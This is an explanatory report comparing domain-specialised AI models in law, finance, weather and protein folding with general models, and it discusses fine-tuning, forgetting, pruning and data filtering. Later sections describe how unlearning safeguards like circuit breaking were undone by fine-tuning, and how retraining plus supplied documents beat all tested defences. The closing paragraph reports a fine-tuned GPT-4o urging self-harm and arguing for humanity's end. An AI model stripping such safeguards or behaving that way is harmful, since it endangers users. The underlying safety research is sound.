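| Test | Qwen base | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All legal tests (average) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 76.5 |
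| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| ContractScrub (contracts) | 40.9 | 56.3 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| US bar exam questions | 86.8 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| Law school exam questions | 83.5 | 82.9 | 93.9 | 89.0 |
| All tax tests (average) | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 83.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 | 50.8 |

The training raised the legal average by about five points, to the same level as Claude Opus 4.8. It helped most with long practical tasks and contract work. Scores on exam questions, which mainly test knowledge and reasoning, rose four points in one case and fell slightly in the other. This pattern makes sense if a large general-purpose model has already been trained on a great deal of legal text but less on the work of a law firm.

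The tie with Opus depends partly on the choice of tests. The legal average includes several tests that Thomson Reuters wrote itself. Published questions can leak into training data and rarely resemble a lawyer's daily work, so it had good reason to write its own. But a company that designs both the model and the test will tend to value the same things in each. On seven public legal tests that Chen and colleagues list separately, Thomson averages 69.6, the base model 63.2 and Opus 72.5. The gain over the base model is slightly larger on these tests, but Thomson no longer matches the best general model.

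An earlier announcement, *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026), made the comparison look more favourable to Thomson. It reported that Thomson scored 35.2% on PRBench, a hard set of legal questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%. According to a note, Thomson used extra computation for its answers, while GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning mode switched off. In the technical report, Thomson scores 31.6% on the same questions.

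The training can also be compared with that extra computation. Chen and colleagues tested a method called fusion, in which the model writes three answers and then combines them into a fourth. Across four groups of tests, the base averaged about 65% with one answer and 71.2% with fusion, while Thomson averaged 71.9% with one answer. Fusion therefore gave the untrained base most of the benefit of the training, at about four times the cost per question. For these tests, the training is mainly a way to save money, which could matter a lot to a company that reviews millions of documents but very little to a small firm that asks a few hard questions a week.

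The results also go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with models available in the summer of 2026. On Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%, and its successor Opus 5 scored 55.3%. Thomson is not in that ranking. Vals AI tested it separately and gave it 73.4%, but that score allows partial credit, so it can't be compared with the others. To keep up, Thomson Reuters will have to repeat its training on newer base models. It says a second round should be faster, and most of the $40 million went on methods it can reuse.

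### What the company's data added

Thomson Reuters claims that its training produces gains "that content access alone does not." The fairest test of this claim is a set of 53 research questions written by legal experts. Every model used the same software and search tools, and a language model graded the reports, mostly on completeness and on whether the citations supported the claims. The Qwen base model scored 87.3%, Thomson Reuters' trained version scored 88.9%, and Opus 4.8 scored 90.8%. The training improved Qwen beyond what content access had given it, but Opus, a stronger general-purpose model, scored higher without that training.

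Thomson's reports were more complete than the base model's (0.87 compared with 0.82), but their citations were no more reliable (0.83 compared with 0.85). The step that changed the model's values had lowered both scores to 0.71, and much of the later training went into recovering that loss.

The company's largest study compared models together with their search tools. Thirty-five lawyers who work as legal editors wrote 3,035 questions from their own practice and daily life, and chose between two unlabelled answers to each. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could search the web. On legal questions, the editors preferred Thomson 54% to 64% of the time and the other model 26% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. They rated Thomson's answers as more complete and useful, but about equally sound in law. On general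 questions, Thomson's lead was smaller, and GPT-5.6 Terra came within three points of it.

These results measure the combined effect of training and data. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues also compared the full Thomson system with reduced versions of itself, and found mixed evidence for the value of the legal databases. Against a version with only the news search, editors preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced one on 24%. Against a version with no tools, they preferred the full system 41% of the time and the reduced one 40%.

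This may be because the news search did harm. A model that can only search the news may base its answer to a legal question on whatever it finds there, when it would have done better answering from memory. If so, the 57% figure overstates what the databases contribute. The editors may also not have checked every citation when choosing between two fluent answers, in which case the study would miss the main benefit of a legal database. In *VLAIR*, experts marked citations separately, and the specialised tools did better on them. A firm that needs to file an answer in court should give that result more weight than an overall preference.

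A law firm that subscribes to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal gets the company's own domain model, Thomson, and several general-purpose frontier models from other companies. Thomson is the default in Tabular Analysis, which answers set questions about large numbers of documents, though customers can select another model. Bulk document review suits a specialised model because the task is repetitive, the cost adds up and errors are easy to measure. CoCounsel uses the other companies' models for work where Thomson has no clear advantage.

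### Harvey's Tenet

For years, Harvey relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to do its customers' work, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. Some critics therefore expect better general models to make Harvey unnecessary. In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins call this a serious argument but say they don't know whether it is right. Tenet is part of Harvey's response, but the company describes it as a research preview and has yet to bring the work into its main product.

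Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a model built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey trained it by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Each task contains a short request from a law firm partner, a folder of documents about a client, and a hidden list of points that good work must include, about 50 on average. The model searches the folder and writes the requested document, then another language model checks the document against the list and assigns a reward. Harvey used no customer data.

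The training works by comparison. The model tries each task eight times, and the software calculates how far each attempt is above or below the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

It then adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Harvey trained only a low-rank correction to Kimi K3, the same compute-saving method used for the warranty model, but on a much larger scale. The work still took two months on about 150 advanced chips.

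Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark, using tasks that it kept out of training. A task counts as complete only if the response includes every point on a checklist. If a model got each of 50 points right 96% of the time, independently, it would complete only about 13% of tasks (0.96 to the power of 50). Similarly, in *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a version of the benchmark that Vals AI updated on November 19, 2026, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, satisfied 96.3% of the individual points but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Thomson's score of 85.7% on Harvey's benchmark must therefore include partial credit.

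By the strict standard, Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, and came second among the models Harvey compared. On a related test of contract work, it came first, two points above its base. That test has only 50 tasks, so the gain amounts to one task and is weak evidence. On PRBench's hard legal questions, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey says is not statistically significant. As with Thomson, training helped much more with long tasks than with difficult questions.

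Harvey also changed the software around the model, which can itself affect scores. On APEX Agents, a set of simulated professional tasks from the company Mercor, Kimi K3 had a published score of 58.8%, but it scored 67.5% in Harvey's software with no further training. Harvey ran Tenet in its own software but used published scores for rival models, so part of Tenet's lead on that test probably comes from the software. Harvey's software also raised the score of Claude Fable 5, but it lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

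A separate experiment on company mergers measures the two effects one at a time. The model must find risks in a collection of up to 80 million tokens of documents, far more than it can read at once. No ordinary setup found more than 43.8% of the required points. When Harvey had a lead model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, divide the collection among helper models, the score reached 46.1%. Specialised training in this arrangement then raised its score by 14 points, to 60.1%, mainly because GLM-5.2 learned to hand over more of the reading rather than because it learned more law.

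In another Harvey experiment, the distinction between data and training is less clear. Harvey's partner Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a simulated law firm's past cases, partly by having it write notes and partly by changing its parameters. The trained model found relevant past cases about as well as leading frontier models, at a 90% lower cost per query. A general-purpose model can search the same files, but it has to start again with each question. This is probably the strongest reason for a large law firm to train its own model, although real files will be messier than the simulated ones.

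### Finance, tax and insurance

The best-known early evidence against specialised models comes from finance. In March 2023 Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on general text and its own large archive of financial documents. It did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required several steps of arithmetic on company reports, while BloombergGPT answered about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying names in financial text.

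GPT-4's stronger results than BloombergGPT's are better evidence that a larger and more capable model can outweigh good data than that general models beat specialised ones, although people often cite them as proof of the latter. The two models differed in far more than financial training. Thomson and Tenet avoid the disadvantage of a weaker base model by starting from a strong existing one. If a better base appears, their developers can move to it, whereas Bloomberg would have had to pay for the entire training again.

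Recent evidence on specialised models is thinner in finance than in law. Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues introduced the *Finance Agent Benchmark* in 2025, which has 537 questions of the kind analysts ask about company filings. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly, and all the leading models were general-purpose. Vals AI has since tested Thomson on a second version of the benchmark, where it scored 39.0% with a single answer and 42.1% with fusion. Chen and colleagues give no score for the Qwen base on this test, so we can't tell whether Thomson's training helped. That training was aimed at law, tax and journalism, not financial analysis.

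The training did help with tax, which is closer to the work of a finance department. Thomson averaged 85.1% on the company's two tax tests, about three points above its base. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.7% and 86.3% without such training. On Vals AI's much harder tax test, Thomson scored only 44.0%, or 52.8% with fusion. Whether an accountant considers the model reliable enough to use could therefore depend on which test results they see.

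Insurers have even less independent evidence. Ant Group tested its insurance models on its own benchmark, and the warranty team compared its model only with others of similar size, not with the frontier models an insurer could rent. Both teams' models did well, which suggests that specialised training helps with routine insurance work, as it does with bulk document review in law. An insurer could learn more at modest cost by testing a domain model, its base model and a frontier model on a few hundred settled claims, giving all three the same access to the insurer's policies and records.

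## Where does a model built for one task still win?

Single-task models are well ahead of general ones in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. In mathematics, specialised systems led in 2024, but general models overtook them within a year. Single-task models are also the only kind that is clearly narrow because, unlike the legal models built on Qwen and Kimi, they never had general skills to retain.

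### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs a single-task weather model called AIFS ENS. ECMWF's notes on the version it introduced in May 2026 list all the model's inputs and outputs. The inputs are wind, temperature and humidity at up to 14 levels of the atmosphere, plus surface conditions such as soil moisture and ocean waves, on a grid with points about 31 km apart. The outputs are the same quantities six hours later, plus a few others, such as rain and cloud. The model then uses its own output as the next input, and 60 of these steps make a 15-day forecast. Random noise inside the network makes each run slightly different, so a set of 51 runs gives a range of possible outcomes.

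ECMWF trained the model mainly on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines old observations with a physics model. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that the first version learned by minimising an error called the continuous ranked probability score:

score = average distance from forecasts to outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

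The first term penalises forecasts that are far from what happened. The second rewards spread, so that training doesn't push the model to produce 51 copies of the same forecast. Nobody has to grade the forecasts by hand, because the archive already contains the weather that followed.

The first version of the AI model AIFS ENS was up to 25% better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for upper-air conditions. Near the ground, it was better for temperature but worse for wind. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025, both systems predicted too little, and AIFS ENS seemed to fall further short. One likely reason is that the physics model uses a much finer grid of about 9 km. The AI model's great advantage is efficiency. ECMWF (2025) estimates that it produces forecasts over ten times faster and with about a thousandth of the energy.

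A small team can now build a model of this kind. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) describes one that two researchers in Seoul trained in 56 hours on eight high-end chips. It produces a set of 50 forecasts in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. On weather from 2020, which was not in its training data, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on 560 of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. Its average error in predicting the position of tropical cyclones five days ahead was 146 km smaller than ECMWF's.

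Specialised systems still beat general models by a wide margin at weather forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that no agent built on a language model matches them at numerical weather prediction. Such agents help after the forecast is made, for example by interpreting a warning and organising the response. In *Zephyrus* (2025), language models given only text answered 17% of questions about weather data correctly, while one agent with access to the data and suitable tools reached 61.2%. All the models failed completely at three-month global forecasts. Newer models would probably do better on the questions, but a general agent that needs a forecast can run a weather model as a tool.

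The weather models still take their starting conditions from the physics-based system. When ECMWF upgraded that system in 2026, it had to release a new version of AIFS ENS the same day because the old one performed worse with the new inputs. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) say in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that improvement is starting to slow. They expect general coding agents to take over much of the work of building and testing weather models. A weather centre could therefore use a narrow model for its forecasts and still become a large buyer of general agents.

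### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), a review, describes the basic task as turning one sequence of amino acids into one dominant three-dimensional structure. The input is a string of letters, often with related sequences from other organisms, and the output is a set of positions in space. Developers train models for this task on structures that laboratories have determined experimentally and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

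Scoring is automatic here too. A common measure is the TM-score:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

L is the number of amino acids in the chain, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i after software has lined up the two shapes. The scale d₀ depends on L and is about 6 ångströms when L is 250. An amino acid in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum and one that is d₀ away adds ½, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

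Every two years, an international experiment called CASP asks research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not published. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 round, in which most successful groups used some version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Predictions for single proteins had hardly improved since 2022, probably because most already agreed with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions for complexes of several proteins had more room to improve.

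AlphaFold 3 is also much better than older software at predicting how a drug molecule sits in a protein. In *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for a popular physics-based program. The assessors ran both programs themselves, not as blind entries, but they checked that AlphaFold 3 had not trained on data the contestants lacked.

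A model built to predict protein structures still far outperforms a small general language model at that task. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B write out the coordinates of 334 proteins. Its average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05. Further training on proteins, with an added component to produce the coordinates, raised this to 0.17. SimpleFold, a dedicated model, scores 0.83 on the same proteins.

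However, a language model can catch up with enough of the right training. *RumiFold* (2026) describes one that folds proteins and also answers questions about their function. It scored 0.840, slightly above the 0.832 of a SimpleFold model of comparable size, though it was a little less accurate in local detail. A version that used all its capacity for structure scored 0.846, so the ability to answer questions barely lowered the score. The comparison covered only models that work from a single sequence, which is an easier test than a comparison with the best dedicated systems. On the same benchmark, *SeedFold* (2025) reports 0.889 for local accuracy on single proteins, compared with RumiFold's 0.781, although the two may have calculated the measure slightly differently.

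Narrow data can also improve general models. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on protein data, which raised its average score on ten reasoning tests, none of them about protein folding, from 45.1% to 48.3%. A similar experiment with Google's Gemma 4 produced no gain.

### Sorting patients' messages

Many possible uses in hospitals and insurance companies are much more routine. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for messages that patients send online to a public hospital in Guangdong, China. It assigns each message to one of eight categories, such as prescription renewal or a question about test results. It has 100 million parameters and takes about 6 milliseconds per message. The team started from a small pre-trained language model, so the classifier isn't strictly a single-task model, but the finished system can only output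 one of the eight labels.

The team scored each system by F1, which combines precision (the share of messages assigned to a category that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging to a category that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 0.680 averaged over the categories. HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.595, and a general Qwen model of the same size scored 0.585. On 497 messages from a national website, the classifier's score fell to about 0.58 and Qwen's to 0.39.

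Only the classifier had trained on the hospital's labelled messages. The two language models were given no examples, and both were small and several years behind the frontier. Xu and colleagues accept that their result shows the value of training for the task rather than an advantage of small models, and that a larger model with the same training might do even better. The classifier also gets about three messages in ten wrong, and no hospital has yet used it in live work. It found 169 of 180 prescription renewals in the test, which might be accurate enough to send those requests to a faster queue. The hospital would still need a different system, or a person, to handle them.

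### Mathematics

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the best AI results came from two specialised systems, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It trained by attempting a huge number of problems and learning from each proof that passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested extra points and lines, with a program that worked out their consequences. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

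A year later, general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Google had given its model some extra preparation in mathematics, but the underlying model was Gemini, which also writes software and answers emails.

By late 2026 general models were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. General models can also write proofs in Lean, so they can use the same checker that made AlphaProof's specialised training possible.

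### What favours a single-task model

These cases suggest five conditions under which a model built for one task still wins: the inputs and outputs are fixed, there is plenty of data of one kind, a computer can score the answers, the task needs little language, and it needs little planning. The table applies these conditions to each case and, for comparison, to legal research.

| Task | Fixed inputs and outputs | Plentiful data of one kind | Automatic scoring | Language or planning | Current leader |
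|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Single-task models |
| Shape of one protein | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Single-task models |
| Shape of an RNA molecule | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Hybrid methods |
| Sorting patients' messages | Yes | Some | Yes, after people label examples | Some language | Small classifier, against untrained rivals |
| Proving theorems | No | Little in formal language | Yes | A lot of both | General models |
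| Legal research | No | Mixed | Partly | A lot of both | General models |

Results on RNA show how much deep learning depends on data. RNA is a chain-like molecule, like a protein, and researchers have tried the same methods on both. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that in the 2024 round of CASP, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than traditional approaches did, and that both did very badly when no related structure was known. They think the main reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. A company with a well-defined task and a few hundred past cases may also have too little data.

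Automatic scoring isn't enough for a narrow model to win, as mathematics shows. To prove a hard theorem, a system has to choose intermediate goals and borrow ideas from other areas, most of which mathematicians have written down in ordinary language. A general model can learn from that writing and also use an automatic proof checker. Learning from text doesn't give it a comparable advantage in forecasting tomorrow's air pressure.

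### The bitter lesson

Some people expect general models to win everywhere eventually, and they often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that AI systems with built-in human knowledge have repeatedly lost to simpler methods, mainly search and learning, that make better use of growing computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

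Sutton's essay is about general methods, though, and a general method can produce a very narrow model. AIFS ENS learned from data what physicists had spent decades writing into equations, but it only forecasts the weather. SimpleFold also supports Sutton's argument. It replaces much of the specialised machinery in earlier protein-folding models with standard components, and *SimpleFold* (2025) reports an average TM-score of 0.720 on one set of hard proteins, compared with 0.701 for ESMFold, an established model.

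Other evidence is less favourable to Sutton's essay. The best group on RNA in CASP combined deep learning with a traditional method, and a group that added physics-based software to AlphaFold did impressively on antibodies, which are difficult for AlphaFold alone. Weather models still depend on physics for their starting conditions. Human knowledge still seems useful where data is scarce, though Sutton could reply that this will change as the data grows.

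The stronger claim, that one broad model will beat many narrow ones, needs a separate argument. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss one from statistics, called Stein's paradox. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of several unrelated quantities. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, but if there are at least three of them, this rule has a lower expected total error:

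estimate = (1 − (p − 2)σ²/S) × measurement

Here p is the number of quantities, σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten quantities, a variance of 1 and a sum of 20, the rule multiplies every measurement by 0.6. Pooling helps even though the quantities are unrelated, which suggests that a model trained on everything could beat a collection of specialists.

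El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the argument ignores the cost of computing, and this objection is strong for weather forecasting. The first AIFS ENS had 229 million parameters, compared with the hundreds of billions in a large language model, so a general model would have to be much more accurate to justify the expense. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse, and a weather centre cares about only one of the tasks.

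Experiments on whether language training helps with numerical forecasts have given mixed results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites one study in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and a larger one in which the language model helped. For now, the strong version of the bitter lesson fits mathematics well and weather badly. Protein folding is in between, since RumiFold suggests that a broader model can match a narrow one of similar size after being trained specifically to fold proteins.

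### How much professional work qualifies

Tasks that meet the conditions include flagging suspicious X-rays at a hospital, scoring insurance claims for fraud and sorting a law firm's documents by type. These tasks can involve very large numbers of decisions. At the hospital in Guangdong, questions about symptoms, test results and prescription renewals made up 71% of the labelled messages, and a classifier could in principle route them all.

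Much less of the professionals' time is likely to qualify. After the classifier routes a message about a test result, someone has to read the patient's record, work out what the result means and explain it. Handling a whole insurance claim, as Allianz's agents are meant to, involves reading letters in many forms and deciding what to ask for next. Legal research and treatment planning are similar. To get a reliable figure, someone would have to break these jobs into tasks and check each one against the conditions. But most of the work buyers now give to general agents probably fails the conditions on language and planning alone.

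In the tasks that suit them best, single-task models take little business from general agents. AIFS ENS competes with a physics simulation, and AlphaFold with laboratory experiments and older modelling software. An insurer that buys a fraud model may well be replacing an earlier fraud model, and it will still want another system to write to customers.

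## Does specialising a model remove its general abilities?

Specialising a model usually removes very little of its general ability. Most professional work needs language and planning, so a law firm or insurer that wants a specialised model will normally get a general-purpose model that a developer has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning tends to leave the model's other abilities in place, and developers work to keep them. Some methods do make a model narrower, but the most durable one has to begin before anyone trains the base model.

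### What fine-tuning changes

A language model predicts the next token in a text. To fine-tune it for insurance, a developer feeds it insurance documents, and software measures how far its predictions were from the words that actually came next. This error is called the loss. The software then works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves it a tiny distance. In its simplest form the rule is:

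new value = old value − learning rate × slope of the loss

A parameter of 0.8, with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00001, becomes 0.79998. The software repeats this update for each batch of documents.

Fine-tuning weakens an old ability only as a side effect, when the new task changes parameters that the old one also needs. It does not specifically remove knowledge of chemistry or Python. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. An ability may seem to have gone, but a little more training on a relevant task brings it back.

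The side effects can still be severe. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. Each time it learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The team then repeated the experiment with replay, which means mixing examples of the old tasks into the new training:

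total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed examples

The number λ controls how much weight the old tasks get. With replay the forgetting disappeared, even though the team had stored no old examples and instead used ones generated by a frozen copy of the model. The same method worked on a small Llama model that the team taught to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model lose some general knowledge, but a penalty for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself almost eliminated this forgetting.

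How much a model forgets also depends on its spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, enough to fill its capacity. After that, it couldn't get better at Spanish without getting worse at English. Among models that were equally skilled before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

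### Why developers preserve general abilities

Medical work also depends on general skills such as following instructions, so a medical model that loses them becomes worse at medicine too. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes how researchers therefore merged medical models with their original versions, much as Thomson Reuters blended old and new parameters.

Merging seems to preserve a specialised model's general abilities. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports on eight German clinical models of several sizes and families, tested on general knowledge, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning. After medical training and merging, each model's average score matched or beat that of the model it came from.

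According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the most widely adopted defence against losing general abilities is replay, which mixes some of a model's original training data into its new training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes mixing in some of the original training data of the base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and using the unmodified model to generate further examples aimed at chat, instruction following and reasoning.

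Replay can even improve performance on the specialised task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites experiments by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made training on the target data up to about twice as efficient. So a developer who cares only about law may still have a commercial reason to keep general text in the training data. The techniques that improve models in a domain also preserve their general abilities, as with Thomson and MedGemma.

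### Why narrow training can fail

A developer could avoid the problem by training a network on only one field, as weather centres do. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a toy task to show why this sometimes fails.

Here is a smaller version of it. The input has two switches, A and B, and four data bits, each 0 or 1. Switch A refers to the first two bits and switch B to the last two. The network must answer 1 if the bits that the switches refer to contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they contain an even number. Suppose the data bits are 1, 0, 1, 1:

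| Switches on | Relevant bits | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

A network that has already learned A and B can solve the last row easily by applying the same odd-or-even rule to their answers, 1 and 0. A network trained only on examples with both switches on has to find all four relevant bits at once. Finding some of them doesn't improve its predictions, because even three of the four bits give no information about the answer.

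The real experiment had four switches and 64 data bits, with four bits per switch, so the combined task depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it.

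Drafting a contract may be a skill of this kind, because it builds on grammar, arithmetic and common sense, which a model learns more easily from other text. That would help explain why the best legal models start from general ones. But the researchers call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They also point out that developers can train self-driving cars without a huge amount of text.

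### Cutting skills out afterwards

If broad training is necessary, a developer could train a general model first and then remove what the buyer doesn't need. Pruning does this by deleting parts of the network. The developer switches off each artificial neuron in turn, measures how much the loss on the buyer's task changes, and deletes those with the least effect.

Removing a model's unwanted skills is harder when they share neurons with the skills being kept. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two separate families of tasks, then pruned the networks to keep only one skill. The two skills were often entangled, so even after the team had removed as many neurons as it could without losing the wanted skill, a little extra training could recover part of the unwanted one. The degree of entanglement varied with each network's random starting values.

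The team got a cleaner result by training on the wanted task with a penalty before pruning:

total loss = loss on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons)

The penalty pushes the size of a whole neuron towards zero unless the wanted task needs that neuron. A neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has a size of 5. In the toy network, the penalty erased the unwanted skill, and the team could not recover it at any level of pruning.

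Distillation on a single task instead trains a student model that starts with random parameter values, so it has no earlier abilities to keep. This method was less efficient than pruning in these experiments. For recognising even digits, pruning a larger network produced smaller models from fewer examples than distillation did. For predicting Python code, pruning and retraining a Llama model with 1 billion parameters also worked better than distillation.

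In the Python experiment, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had apparently not found a separate set of Python neurons. This counts against pruning as a way to narrow a model. The team didn't test the pruned digit and Python models on other tasks, so these smaller models may have kept other abilities.

Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge of one subject, such as dangerous biology, from a trained model. One leading method, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that dangerous text produces while leaving the activity from harmless text unchanged. The protection appears effective before further training, but it quickly wore off when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned such models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A company could therefore remove the protection by accident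 while adapting the model to its own documents.

Combining unlearning with distillation may be more robust. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes work by Lee and colleagues, who made a model unlearn a subject and then distilled it into a fresh model. The fresh model could match one that had never seen the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues tested this only on models with up to 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

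### Filtering the training data

The most convincing way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on all the data and others after removing documents related to biological threats.

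The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A gentler version removed only those that a small language model classified as really about the dangerous subject. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

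The usual benchmark of biothreat knowledge is multiple-choice, and a model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder test that doesn't show the options side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

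The knowledge was also hard to put back. After 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, the filtered models remained well behind the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can run more. They think good data would be harder to get, because the dataset and benchmark they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

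A serious gap in filtering is that the filtered models could use a supplied passage containing the answer about as well as the unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence stopped an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce toxic text. The models were also small, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original benchmark.

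Rathi and Radford have since tested a finer filter, which removes individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so a history article that mentions a drug in one sentence would lose only the relevant words. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an ordinary model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed.

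The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

These filters keep a general model from learning one subject. To limit a model to law, a developer would have to remove nearly everything else from the training data, and the toy experiment suggests that the model might then learn law badly. Thomson Reuters and Harvey also started from finished Chinese models, so it was too late for either company to filter the original training data.

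### When narrow data has broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on other subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it told users to harm themselves or argued for the end of humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

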